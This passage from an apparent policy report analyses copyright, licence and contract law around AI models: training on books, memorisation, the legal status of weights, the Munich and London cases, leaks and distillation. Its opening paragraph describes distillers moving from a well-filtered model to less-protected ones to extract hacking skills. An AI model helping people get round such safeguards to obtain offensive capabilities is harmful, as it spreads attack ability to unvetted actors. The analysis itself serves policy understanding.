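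Restricting access to the model seems to work better. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. Filters on a public model can also help. Zhipu gave up trying to distil hacking skills from Fable because of its safeguards, then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which its staff thought were less well protected. One developer's defences may therefore send distillers to a competitor, and a filter on the newest model does little if distillers can still get most of the same skills from an older one.

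## Copyright claims by people whose work trained the model

Anthropic and OpenAI object when rivals train on their models' answers, but both companies trained those models on other people's books and articles, mostly without permission. Many of the writers and publishers have sued. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than 100 pending lawsuits over copyright and generative AI.

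Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it and distribute the copies, subject to exceptions. It protects the way a work expresses facts and ideas, but not the facts and ideas themselves. An author can claim that a developer copied a book to train a model, that the model contains a copy of the book, or that the model's answers reproduce it. A developer can lose on one of these claims and win on the others.

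| Claim | Product | Hosted model | Copied weights | Student model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training copied the work | Not directly | Only if a court orders the model's destruction | Not directly | Only if the student's developer copied the work too |
| The model contains a copy | Only by depriving it of its model | Yes | Yes, but each holder separately | Only if the student memorised the work too |
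| An answer reproduces the work | Yes | Usually only through a filter | Yes, if the owner can find whoever runs them | Only if its own answers reproduce the work |

### Copying for training

Developers generally admit that training involves copying, since they have to download or scan a book and store the file before they can train a network on it. American developers defend this as fair use, an exception that courts apply case by case. Judges usually give the most weight to the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work, but they also consider the nature of the work and how much of it the developer copied.

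In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over a library of books that Anthropic had assembled for training and other uses. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and had bought and scanned millions of printed books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training was fair use because its purpose, building a model that writes new text, was very different from the purpose of the books. He held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The claim over the pirated copies was to go to trial.

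Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors. He agreed that training was highly transformative, but thought that developers would generally need to pay for the books they used, because a model can flood the market with competing books, even if none of them resembles the originals. A romance novelist, for example, might lose sales to thousands of cheap machine-written romances. Alsup had rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce more competing authors. Meta won only because the authors had offered too little evidence of such harm, so other authors with better evidence could still beat Meta.

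The law professor Edward Lee defended the judges' shared view that training has a transformative purpose in testimony to the Senate that July. He also stressed how new and divisive the question was (Lee, 2025). A third judge, Stephanos Bibas, had already rejected fair use in a case about an older kind of AI. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal research tool on summaries owned by Thomson Reuters, and Bibas ruled against it mainly because the tool competed with Thomson Reuters' own. Ross appealed, and in March 2026 it told the appeals court that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026).

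The US Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress, took a position closer to Chhabria's. Its May 2025 report concluded that only some training is fair use. The office thought fair use would not usually protect a company that commercially used huge numbers of works to produce content that competes with them, especially if the company had obtained the works illegally. The Trump administration dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report came out, and she challenged her removal.

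On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department took the opposite view in the New York lawsuits against OpenAI. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, thinks this was the federal government's first direct intervention in the training cases. In its filing, available through The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), the department argues that rules holding back the American AI industry "threaten national security" and help foreign competitors who ignore them. It also argues that licence fees would leave only the largest technology companies able to train models, and would mostly enrich old media companies with large archives.

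The department's main legal argument is that courts should judge training separately from answers. Training shows nothing to the public, so on this view it cannot replace anyone's newspaper subscription, and a copyright owner can bring a separate claim over an answer that copies an article. In its filing, the department criticises Chhabria for merging the two. It points out that Joan Didion taught herself to write by typing out Ernest Hemingway's stories, and that nobody thinks she owed him money for her later books. But Chhabria was worried about quantity, and a model's customers can produce a thousand novels a week, far more than Didion could have written.

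The national security argument is harder to fit into the law. Courts can consider the public benefits of copying, as the filing notes, but a benefit to the country does not by itself show that a company should get its raw material free; the government, for example, pays for steel. The court may give the government's view some weight but does not have to follow it.

Even if authors win this argument, the infringement is what the developer did before finishing the model. Somebody who later downloads the weights has not copied the training library, and neither has a company that trains a student model on the original model's answers, although that company may have a library of its own. Some plaintiffs tried to close this gap by arguing that a model is automatically a derivative work, meaning an adaptation, of everything in its training data. Lemley and Cooper report that American courts have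 generally rejected this argument.

### When a model contains a copy

An author has a stronger claim if they can show that the work is still in the weights. Models sometimes memorise training text, retaining it closely enough for someone to extract it. Lemley and Cooper describe memorisation as a property of the probabilities that the weights produce. At every step of a memorised passage, one continuation is far more likely than the rest, whereas a sentence ordinarily has many plausible continuations.

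Small differences in these probabilities have large effects over a long passage, because the probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

If a model gives each of the next 50 tokens in a book a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce all 50 about 60 per cent of the time. At 0.9 per token, the chance is about 0.5 per cent, and at 0.5 it is roughly one in a thousand trillion. A user can also set the software to always choose the likeliest token. The model will then reproduce the passage every time if each of the book's tokens is the likeliest at its position, even by a small margin.

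Using this rule, Lemley, Cooper and their collaborators extracted a nearly complete copy of the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models. Most of the differences from the original were in formatting or between British and American spelling. Yet in *Kadrey*, an expert who tried to make Meta's models reproduce the plaintiffs' books had got no more than about 50 words from any book. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and people quote Harry Potter online much more than they quote most books.

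No model can memorise everything. Lemley and Cooper quote a former head of Stability AI, who said that the company had compressed 100 terabytes of images, about 2 billion pictures, into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is a reduction from about 50,000 bytes per picture to one or two. The model could still hold a few pictures in detail if it held almost nothing specific about the others.

Lemley and Cooper therefore expect American courts to decide separately for each work whether the model contains a copy, and to find one only if the work is straightforward to extract. They do not much like this result as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic in these two cases, but had no such clients by July 2026. The Copyright Office went further, reasoning that anything the weights contain is a fixed copy because the weights are stored on a physical medium. No American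 court had decided the point by the summer of 2026.

If a model's weights contain a copy of a book, making the model infringes copyright unless an exception applies, and so does downloading it, even if nobody ever asks the model for the book. A filter in the product would not change this, because it stops the copy from reaching the user but leaves it in the weights. This is the only claim by authors that applies to each new holder of the weights.

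### Munich and London

In November 2025, courts in Germany and England reached apparently opposite conclusions on copyright claims against AI developers within a week of each other. In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word when GEMA asked it simple questions.

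OpenAI argued that its models don't store specific texts and only reflect what they have learned from their training data as a whole. It also argued that users were responsible for the answers because they had written the prompts. On 11 November the Munich court rejected both arguments. It compared the answers with the lyrics in the training data, decided that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by chance, and concluded that the model contained them. The court held that storing the lyrics as probabilities made no difference, since a person could make them readable again with technical help. It also held OpenAI responsible for the answers because simple prompts had produced them.

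The EU's copyright exception for text and data mining lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has reserved the right. The Munich court accepted that this could cover copies made in preparing a training set, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping them is no longer analysis and harms songwriters' ability to sell their lyrics.

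According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. The case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI's appeal is pending. The storage part of the order does not appear to cover a model on a server in Texas, but the rest of the order still applies to that model's answers to users in Germany.

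In the London case, Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights people in Britain could download. During the trial, Getty dropped its complaint about training because it had no evidence that any training took place in the UK, Tobitt (2025) reported. It also dropped its copyright claim about the model's pictures because Stability had by then blocked the prompts that produced them.

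That left a claim about importing the model. English law treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights were such a copy (Adde, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2026). On 4 November Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that an "article" can be intangible, so weights could in principle qualify. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty's photographs and never had. Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) summarises this as no "copies in the model". Getty won only a limited finding of trade mark infringement.

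The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA proved that the model could output the lyrics of particular songs, and the Munich court inferred from this that the model contained them. Getty argued that copying during training was enough, and did not try to prove that the weights contained particular photographs. An English judge might still find a copy in a model that outputs the lyrics of a whole song, and a German judge might dismiss a claim over a photograph that nobody could extract. The courts did differ in approach, since the Munich court relied on the model's output, while the London judge relied on how the weights are made and what they hold.

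*Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that the judge allowed Getty to appeal in December 2025. She thought the point could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software, and the Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled on it yet. If Getty wins, a company that brings a model into Britain could be liable because the model's developer copied photographs abroad, whether or not the model memorised them, if the company had reason to know about the copying. Importing for private and domestic use does not infringe, so someone who downloads the weights to a home computer would still not be liable.

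GEMA has since won a second case in Munich, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that on 31 July 2026 the court again held that the model had memorised the songs and that the text and data mining exception did not cover this. A case summary by the law firm CMS adds that Suno had obtained music by stream-ripping, or saving permanent copies from a streaming service. Suno has to stop using the songs without consent, disclose information and pay damages, but the judgment was not final when CMS described it.

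GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* reports that the court also found that Suno's training in the United States broke American law. This is the winning party's account, and an American court would not have to agree. But if the finding stands, a developer that avoids an unfavourable ruling at home could still face one abroad over the same training run.

### Copying in the answers

A claim that a model's answers infringe is easier to prove, because the author can compare the answer with the original. American courts have let several such claims proceed, including some by the *New York Times* against OpenAI and Microsoft. They require the answer to be substantially similar to something the author wrote, and have not accepted that every answer infringes just because the model learned from copyrighted books.

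The most important European case on chatbots' answers is *Like Company v Google*, the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, complained that Google's Gemini chatbot had reused its articles, including one about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini can search the web and give the model the articles it finds along with the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This lets the model use articles that were not in its training data.

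On 3 November, Advocate General Szpunar advised the court not to answer the Hungarian court's questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He still gave a provisional view that the text and data mining exception generally permits training if the developer had lawful access and the owner had not reserved the right (Hannes Snellman, *AI And Copyright*, 2026).

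This is more favorable to developers than the Munich judgments, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with them, because a court could allow the copying needed for training and still object to a finished model that recites a song. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich court noted in the OpenAI case that the Hungarian case would clarify how to interpret the exception.

Szpunar proposes a substitution test for a chatbot's answers. An answer reproduces an article if the article's form of expression remains so recognisable in it that the reader does not need the original. Paraphrasing is not a complete defence, but a bare report of the facts is allowed. The chatbot may also infringe if it got round a paywall or similar barrier to reach the article. Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* adds that the provider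 is responsible if infringement is built into its business model or if it has not taken credible measures to prevent it. Occasional accidents would not be enough to make the provider responsible.

Szpunar doubted that Google had infringed in this case, because the example answer did not seem to keep the article's expression and Google appeared to have suitable safeguards. Landauro and Foo (2026) report in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* that his opinion does not bind the court, but that the court follows most such opinions and will rule in the coming months.

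Szpunar's test mostly concerns the product. Google could comply by changing what Gemini fetches and how closely it may follow its sources' wording, without changing the model's weights. If a downloaded model recites a memorised song on someone's laptop, the songwriter may have a valid claim but no way of learning about it. A student model could reproduce the song too, but only if its developer trained it on the lyrics or on answers that contained them. Developers who distil a model for its programming skills would rarely collect lyrics, but they might well collect copyrighted code that the teacher model had memorised.

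### Damages, injunctions and destruction

A copyright owner who wins can ask for money, an injunction against further infringement, and the destruction of infringing copies. In the United States, an owner who registered the work in time can choose statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For a pirate library containing 500,000 eligible works, the total would be between $375 million and $75 billion.

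Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion in September 2025, before a jury could set damages. It agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries and any copies made from them, except where it had a duty to preserve them as evidence. It did not require Anthropic to delete, retrain or change any model. Authors gave up claims about past use of the listed books but kept any claims about answers that reproduce the books. Anthropic got no licence for future training.

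This followed from Alsup's ruling that the library was unlawful but the training was lawful, so the authors had little basis for demanding the model's destruction. An author who proved that the weights contain a copy of their work would be in a stronger position, because American copyright law lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and the articles used to reproduce them. The *New York Times* relied on this power in its 2023 complaint when it asked for the destruction of the GPT models and training sets that incorporate its work.

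A judge does not have to grant such a request, and probably would not if the *Times* proved only that a few articles could be extracted. The Justice Department opposes such broad remedies in its filing, arguing that a "tiny sliver" of answers that reconstruct articles could not justify cutting off a model's other uses.

Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* reports that the court required OpenAI to prevent further infringement, even though it recognised how hard it is to remove training data from a finished model. Bird & Bird suggest filters, licences and retraining of later versions. A filter would stop most recitations but would leave the lyrics in the weights, which the court had treated as a separate infringement. OpenAI could solve both problems by paying GEMA for a licence, as GEMA wants it to do.

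These remedies, like other orders against a developer, do not affect copies of the weights that other people already have. J. K. Rowling could in theory sue each person who has downloaded Llama 3.1 70B, but she would have to find them, and a court would have to accept that the weights contain her book.

### The AI Act's copyright policy

The EU AI Act requires model providers to have a copyright policy that covers, in particular, how they find and respect copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. Providers that follow the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice promise to obey robots.txt, a file that lists the pages web crawlers should avoid. They also promise not to bypass paywalls or crawl websites that authorities have identified as persistently infringing copyright, to reduce the risk that their models give infringing answers, and to give copyright owners a way to complain.

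Copyright law is territorial, so a French newspaper generally cannot use French law against copying that takes place in California or Beijing. The Act is meant to solve this problem by applying its copyright duties to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the training occurred (The Next Web, 2026). The explicit statement of this rule is in the Act's preamble, which says that providers should not gain an advantage by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not itself create duties, so a provider could dispute how far the duty extends.

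Even where the duty applies, it does not make lawful copying abroad an infringement or give the newspaper a right to damages. Like a provider's other basic duties, it applies to providers of open-weight and student models offered in the EU, but not to someone who only downloads and runs the weights.

### Copyright as a brake on frontier models

Some people who worry about powerful AI hope that copyright will slow it down, since copyright law already exists and has more severe penalties than most AI laws. Frontier developers need enormous amounts of text, most of it under copyright. They argue that if developers had to ask permission for every book and article, they would train fewer models and train them more slowly.

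A developer with permission to use the copyrighted works can build the same model. Copyright law doesn't distinguish between a model that can design a virus and one that can only write poems. A court that finds infringement can let the developer settle the matter by paying, and copyright owners usually want payment. Szpunar warned at the start of his opinion that intellectual property law "can only address a small fraction" of AI's implications, and that fraction does not include dangerous abilities.

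Experiments with unencumbered text give this objection some support. In June 2025, researchers led by EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They trained two models on it, each with 7 billion weights, which performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size, though those were old by then and far from the frontier. There may not be enough unencumbered text to pre-train a frontier model in the usual way. But a developer could add licensed text, text written by its own models, and more reinforcement learning, which relies on practice tasks rather than published books.

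In *Bartz*, Alsup allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans without paying the authors anything further. If buying and scanning a second-hand book cost $20, doing so for seven million books would cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. If other courts follow Alsup, the cost of training lawfully on a book will be closer to the price of a copy than to that of a licence.

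The text that matters most for dangerous abilities may also be the easiest to obtain lawfully. Much software is open source, and many virology papers are free to reuse. After Moonshot tried to remove hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model still succeeded at most of the hacking tasks in the company's test. A copyright claim that removed novels and newspapers would presumably affect hacking ability even less.

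Still, copyright does constrain developers. A bill of $1.5 billion is several times what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives as the cost of developing a leading system, and that money can't be spent on chips. Anthropic could afford it, having raised $13 billion in the same month. A smaller developer probably could not, which is one of the Justice Department's arguments against requiring licences. The department took no position on whether paid licensing would threaten the industry's existence, but said it would at least hamper innovation. As a safety measure, the cost is poorly targeted, because it burdens the companies with the most capable models least and might even protect them from competition.

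Copyright suits have delayed model development only modestly so far. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and in September 2026 the parties were still arguing about whether training is fair use. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept releasing new generations of models. An injunction against training would change this quickly, but no American court appears to have granted one against a frontier developer.

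The most useful effect of these claims may be disclosure. Lawsuits forced Anthropic and Meta to reveal how they had obtained millions of books. The training summaries that the AI Act requires give outsiders less detail, but without a lawsuit. An evaluator could use this information to help determine whether a model learned virology from specialist papers. The information also remains useful after the model's weights have spread, when licence fees and injunctions can do little about them.

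## Copyright claims by the company that made the model

An AI company may want to use copyright to stop a rival from using a stolen copy of its model, even if it has argued in court that authors can't stop it from training on their books. Neither American nor EU law has a special right that covers a whole model. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains that under EU law each component has to qualify for protection under the ordinary rules. The strength of the company's claim therefore depends on which part of the model the rival took.

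### Code, architecture and answers

Engineers write the programs that train and run a model, and copyright protects those programs much as it protects books. This protection gives the developer limited help, because someone who copies the model can do without the original programs. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* points out that the same weights work with a different program if it follows the same architecture. Writing such a program takes far less work than training the model.

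Copyright does not protect a model's architecture, because it treats the architecture as an idea. A developer can stop a competitor from reprinting its technical report, but not from building the network the report describes. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and other companies have used it since. A patent would suit an architecture better, because it protects an invention even against someone who arrives at it independently. But Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* notes that a patent applicant has to publish how the invention works. Frontier developers often prefer secrecy, and according to Sokhansanj, they have not accused distillers of infringing patents.

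*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is the main American case on whether anyone owns a model's answers. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused because the law requires a human author, and a federal appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026).

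The Supreme Court's refusal to hear Thaler's appeal does not endorse the decision below, so Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* goes too far in saying that the refusal essentially applies the human-authorship rule nationwide. The Court could still take up the question in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026). The courts also did not decide how much a person must contribute, because Thaler had waived any claim to be the author himself.

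A chatbot's developer does not own a copyright in the chatbot's answer to a user, because nobody at the company has seen the question. A user who heavily rewrites the answer may own a copyright in the result. OpenAI's terms of service also transfer to the user any rights the company might have in an answer. Sokhansanj opposes creating a new right in such answers, because it would let AI companies control what other people do with text that the companies did not write.

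### Whether anyone wrote the weights

The weights are the most valuable part of a model and the part whose copyright status is least certain. *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), by the French law firm Dreyfus, reports that no court decision has yet recognised copyright in a trained model as such. Henderson and Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), think American law probably leaves weights unprotected in most cases. Their view is not obviously partisan, since Meta, a former client of Lemley's, has claimed copyright in a model.

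Their main reason is authorship. A training program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and no engineer chooses any of them. Repeating the training from a different random starting point would produce different weights but a model that was about as good. The engineers' decisions have a large effect on what the model can do, but very little effect on whether a particular weight is 0.0173 or 0.0206.

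The second objection is that weights are functional. American copyright excludes methods of operation, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that expression dictated by its technical function is not original. Wolters Kluwer considers this objection harder to overcome than the authorship problem, because each weight is an instruction that can only take the form of a number. The authorship problem seems harder, because different sets of numbers can perform the same function but nobody made a creative choice among them. For example, if an engineer swapped two units in a layer and moved their connections with them, the file would change but the model's answers would not.

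The high cost of training does not help the company's copyright claim either. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that hard work alone is not enough for copyright protection.

Supporters of copyright protection for model weights can point to compiled software. A program called a compiler turns a programmer's readable code into numbers that hardly anyone can read, and copyright still protects those numbers even though a machine produced them. But a compiler translates something a person wrote, whereas the weights are not a translation of the training code.

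A model's developer is better compared to a photographer, who can be the author of an image by choosing the subject, angle and light, without placing each grain. Developers choose the data, architecture and training method, and their staff write some of the example answers used in fine-tuning. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether such choices are enough for authorship. The human-author requirement in *Thaler* does not settle it, because a developer could name its engineers as the authors. But the Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give users enough control over an AI system's output to make them its authors. Engineers have even less control over a model's individual weights than users have over its output.

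A developer might also claim copyright in its selection of training data, then argue that the weights are a compressed copy of that selection. This argument would be awkward for a company that authors are suing, because the weights would be a compressed copy of the authors' books as well. American law denies protection to any part of an adaptation that uses someone else's work unlawfully.

### Britain's rule and the EU database right

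Under Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, if a computer generates a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work that has no human author, the law treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it as its author. A developer that gathered the data, hired the engineers and paid for the chips would fit that description well.

Under the UK rule on computer-generated works, the company would still have to show that the weights are a literary work, a category that includes tables and computer programs, and that they are original. British courts now define originality as the author's own intellectual creation, which is hard to apply to a work that by definition has no human author. The best-known judgment on the rule, from 2006, is about the images in an arcade pool game. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government proposed repealing the rule unless it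 received evidence that the rule was useful.

The EU has a separate database right, which requires investment rather than authorship. It protects systematically arranged collections of independent items that people can retrieve individually. Software can easily retrieve a single weight from a file, but that weight is meaningless to a reader. Wolters Kluwer relies on a 2015 case in which the Court of Justice held that a topographic map could be a database, and argues that weights qualify if somebody values them. The comparison seems weak because a publisher of cycling guides can use a single path from a map, while a single weight is useless without the rest of the network.

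The investment must also go into obtaining, checking or presenting the contents, rather than creating them. In 2004 the court denied protection to lists of horse races and football fixtures because the organisers had created the information themselves. Training a model also looks like creation, but Wolters Kluwer argues that it structures information already in the dataset, so its cost could count as investment in presenting that information. OpenAI would find this hard to reconcile with its argument in Munich that its models do not store specific texts.

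If a court accepted the argument, the right would last 15 years, and a substantial new investment would start a new term. It would cover fine-tuned models that kept a substantial part of the original weights. But only people and companies based in the EU can hold the right, so the French developer Mistral could claim it, but OpenAI and Moonshot could not.

### Four ways to replicate a model

Suppose a developer has a model that can write working attacks on web browsers and keeps it private, and four other groups obtain the same ability in different ways.

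| How the group gets the ability | What it copies | Claim under US law | Claim under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies leaked weights | All the weights, perhaps some code | Good for code, doubtful for weights | The same, plus a possible database right for an EU developer |
| Fine-tunes leaked weights | The weights, which it then changes | Doubtful, and harder to prove | The same, plus a possible database right for an EU developer |
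| Trains a student on the model's answers | Answers only | Almost none | Almost none |
| Trains its own model independently | Nothing | None | None |

Copyright works best against exact copying, because the developer can show that the two files match. If the leak included source code, the developer can also ask for an injunction against using that code, although the group using the leaked model could write its own and carry on. If the weights contain a novel, the novelist might have a better claim than the developer, because nobody doubts that a person wrote the novel.

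A group that fine-tunes leaked weights has to copy them first, so it may have infringed copyright before it changes anything. But a full fine-tune can slightly alter almost every weight, and the developer then has to prove that the new model came from the original. The claim would be harder still against someone who publishes only a LoRA adapter, because the adapter contains none of the original weights.

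Monash Lens compares the third group's method, distillation, to reverse engineering, which American courts allowed in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) and *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). In both cases the defendant had copied a game's or console's code while working out how to make a compatible product, which is more than a distiller copies.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *SAS Institute* (2012). World Programming had studied SAS's statistical software and written its own program to do the same things, and the court held that copyright in a program does not cover its functionality. Dreyfus applies the same reasoning to what a trained model does. The developer might have a claim if the student model reproduced text an employee had written, such as a long system prompt, but the distiller could delete such passages before training.

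The fourth group copies nothing, and copyright does not prevent independent creation. Even a competitor who observes how a program behaves and then writes similar software generally does not infringe, according to *Developing and protecting AI systems*, guidance from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The competitor gets a copyright in its own code.

All four groups can now attack the same browsers. The developer's copyright claim is weaker against a group that took less of its expression, but the danger comes from what the model can do. The independent group may be the most worrying of the four, because it knows how to train a more capable model and the group with the stolen file may not.

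### Meta's takedown notices

Meta tried to use copyright to contain the 2023 LLaMA leak. It had given researchers the model under a non-commercial licence, but someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Users soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for its removal, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. American law encourages websites to grant such requests, because a site that promptly removes what a user posted generally doesn't have to pay damages for it.

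One notice, dated 20 March, was about llama-dl, a GitHub repository with a script for downloading the weights. Meta (2023) identified the copied work only as "LLaMA", with a link to the launch announcement, and did not specify whether it was claiming copyright in the weights, the code or both. GitHub applied the notice to llama-dl and other users' copies of it, 403 repositories in total.

The user responded with a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that a company must then go to court to keep the material offline. GitHub restored the repository. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider report, found no sign that Meta had taken further legal action.

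A lawsuit would have been risky for Meta, because losing would have set a precedent that weights are free to copy. Takedown notices can work while that question remains open, but they would not have removed LLaMA from peer-to-peer networks, where no single website holds the file.

### Open-weight licences

An open-weight licence lets people copy a model on certain conditions. With ordinary open-source software, breaking a condition can make the copying a copyright infringement. An American appeals court accepted this in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), after a company reused model-railway software without the credits the software's licence required. But if no copyright covers a model's weights, nobody needs permission to copy them. The licence might still bind someone who agreed to it as a contract, but probably not a stranger who got the file elsewhere.

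In March 2026 two companies faced complaints that they had used Chinese open-weight models without proper credit. On 17 March the Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, developed in a government-backed programme. Rakuten (2026) called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model and offered it under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence. Users found that its configuration file named DeepSeek V3. Rakuten's page for the model lists 671 billion weights, with 37 billion used per token, the same numbers as V3, but credits only "the best from the open-source community".

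Rakuten had also left out DeepSeek's licence, and added DeepSeek's copyright notice only after users complained, according to World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼* (2026), which relayed a report from the Chinese outlet Guancha. Guancha thought that Rakuten had, strictly speaking, broken no law. That is right about building on V3, which the licence allows. But the licence, the MIT licence, requires anyone who passes on the software to include the notice. If Rakuten passed on any of DeepSeek's code without the notice, it probably infringed copyright in that code. Whether it also infringed by passing on the weights depends on whether copyright covers them.

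Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, launched the model Composer 2 two days after Rakuten's release. A developer using the name Fynn intercepted the tool's network traffic and found that the model's internal name referred to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor then admitted that it had built Composer 2 on K2.5 and should have disclosed this, as VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes.

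eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. Cursor therefore used about three times as much computing as the original training did. Under the European Commission's one-third test, that would normally make Cursor the provider of a new model if it offered Composer 2 in the EU. But Moonshot might still own rights in part of Composer 2 if copyright covers weights.

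According to Recording Law's *What Model Is Cursor's Composer 2.0?* (2026), Moonshot's K2.5 has a modified MIT licence that requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5". Cursor was well over the revenue limit. But Moonshot posted that it was proud to have provided the foundation for Cursor's model, and that Cursor had used K2.5 through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. That partnership may have had different terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cursor broke any condition.

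Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot appears to have sued. Both got some credit through public embarrassment, which would have worked even if their weights had no copyright.

It may work less well when a licence requires payment. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a stricter licence. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that companies that offer access to language models as a service and have annual revenue above $20 million must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. If such a company refused, Moonshot would have to show that it has a copyright in the weights or a contract with the company. Many will probably sign anyway, because a legal dispute over their main product could cost more than the fee.

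### Copyright leaves the choice to the developer

Legislators could give developers a clearer right in model weights. Copyright and patent law did not protect microchip layouts well, so in 1984 the US Congress created a separate ten-year right against copying them, with an exception for reverse engineering. A similar right in weights would help a developer act against people who copied or fine-tuned a leaked model, if it could find them. It would not stop a rival that built its own model independently, and it probably would not stop distillation, where a rival trains a model on the outputs of the developer's model.

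Even then, the developer would decide whether anyone could copy the model. Four months after sending its notice to GitHub, Meta released a new model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. A copyright in weights would have supported both the notice and the release, because an owner can forbid copying or permit it.

If a developer publishes a model that can help people make biological weapons, the developer's copyright gives the public no way to object. A regulator cannot enforce that copyright on the public's behalf, and people who download the model have the developer's permission. Z.ai chose to release GLM-5.3, so a stronger copyright in weights would not have prevented the spread of that model's ability to attack browsers.

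## Contracts, trade secrets and computer-access law

Contract, trade-secret and computer-access law depend more on how someone obtained material than on who wrote it, so they may help a developer even if copyright, which depends on authorship, doesn't cover its model's weights and answers. In the United States, the three claims work roughly as follows.

| Claim | What the developer must prove | Stolen weights | Distillation |
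|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | An agreement, a breach and harm | Good against an employee or partner who promised secrecy | Possible against the account holder, if a court enforces the clause |
| Trade-secret theft | A valuable secret, reasonable protection, and improper acquisition, disclosure or use | Strong against the thief and anyone who knowingly uses the weights | Weak for ordinary answers, better for hidden reasoning |
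| Unauthorised computer access | Access to a computer, or part of one, that was closed to the defendant | Strong against an outside hacker, weak against an insider | Weak against an ordinary customer, possible against someone who evades a ban |

### Clauses against competing models

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users except in most of Europe, forbid using ChatGPT's output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". They also forbid extracting output automatically or bypassing usage limits. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses and API customers, prohibit using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model without Anthropic's approval. Customers also may not help anyone else do so, which would cover a reseller that knowingly passes questions to Claude for someone training a competing model on its answers.

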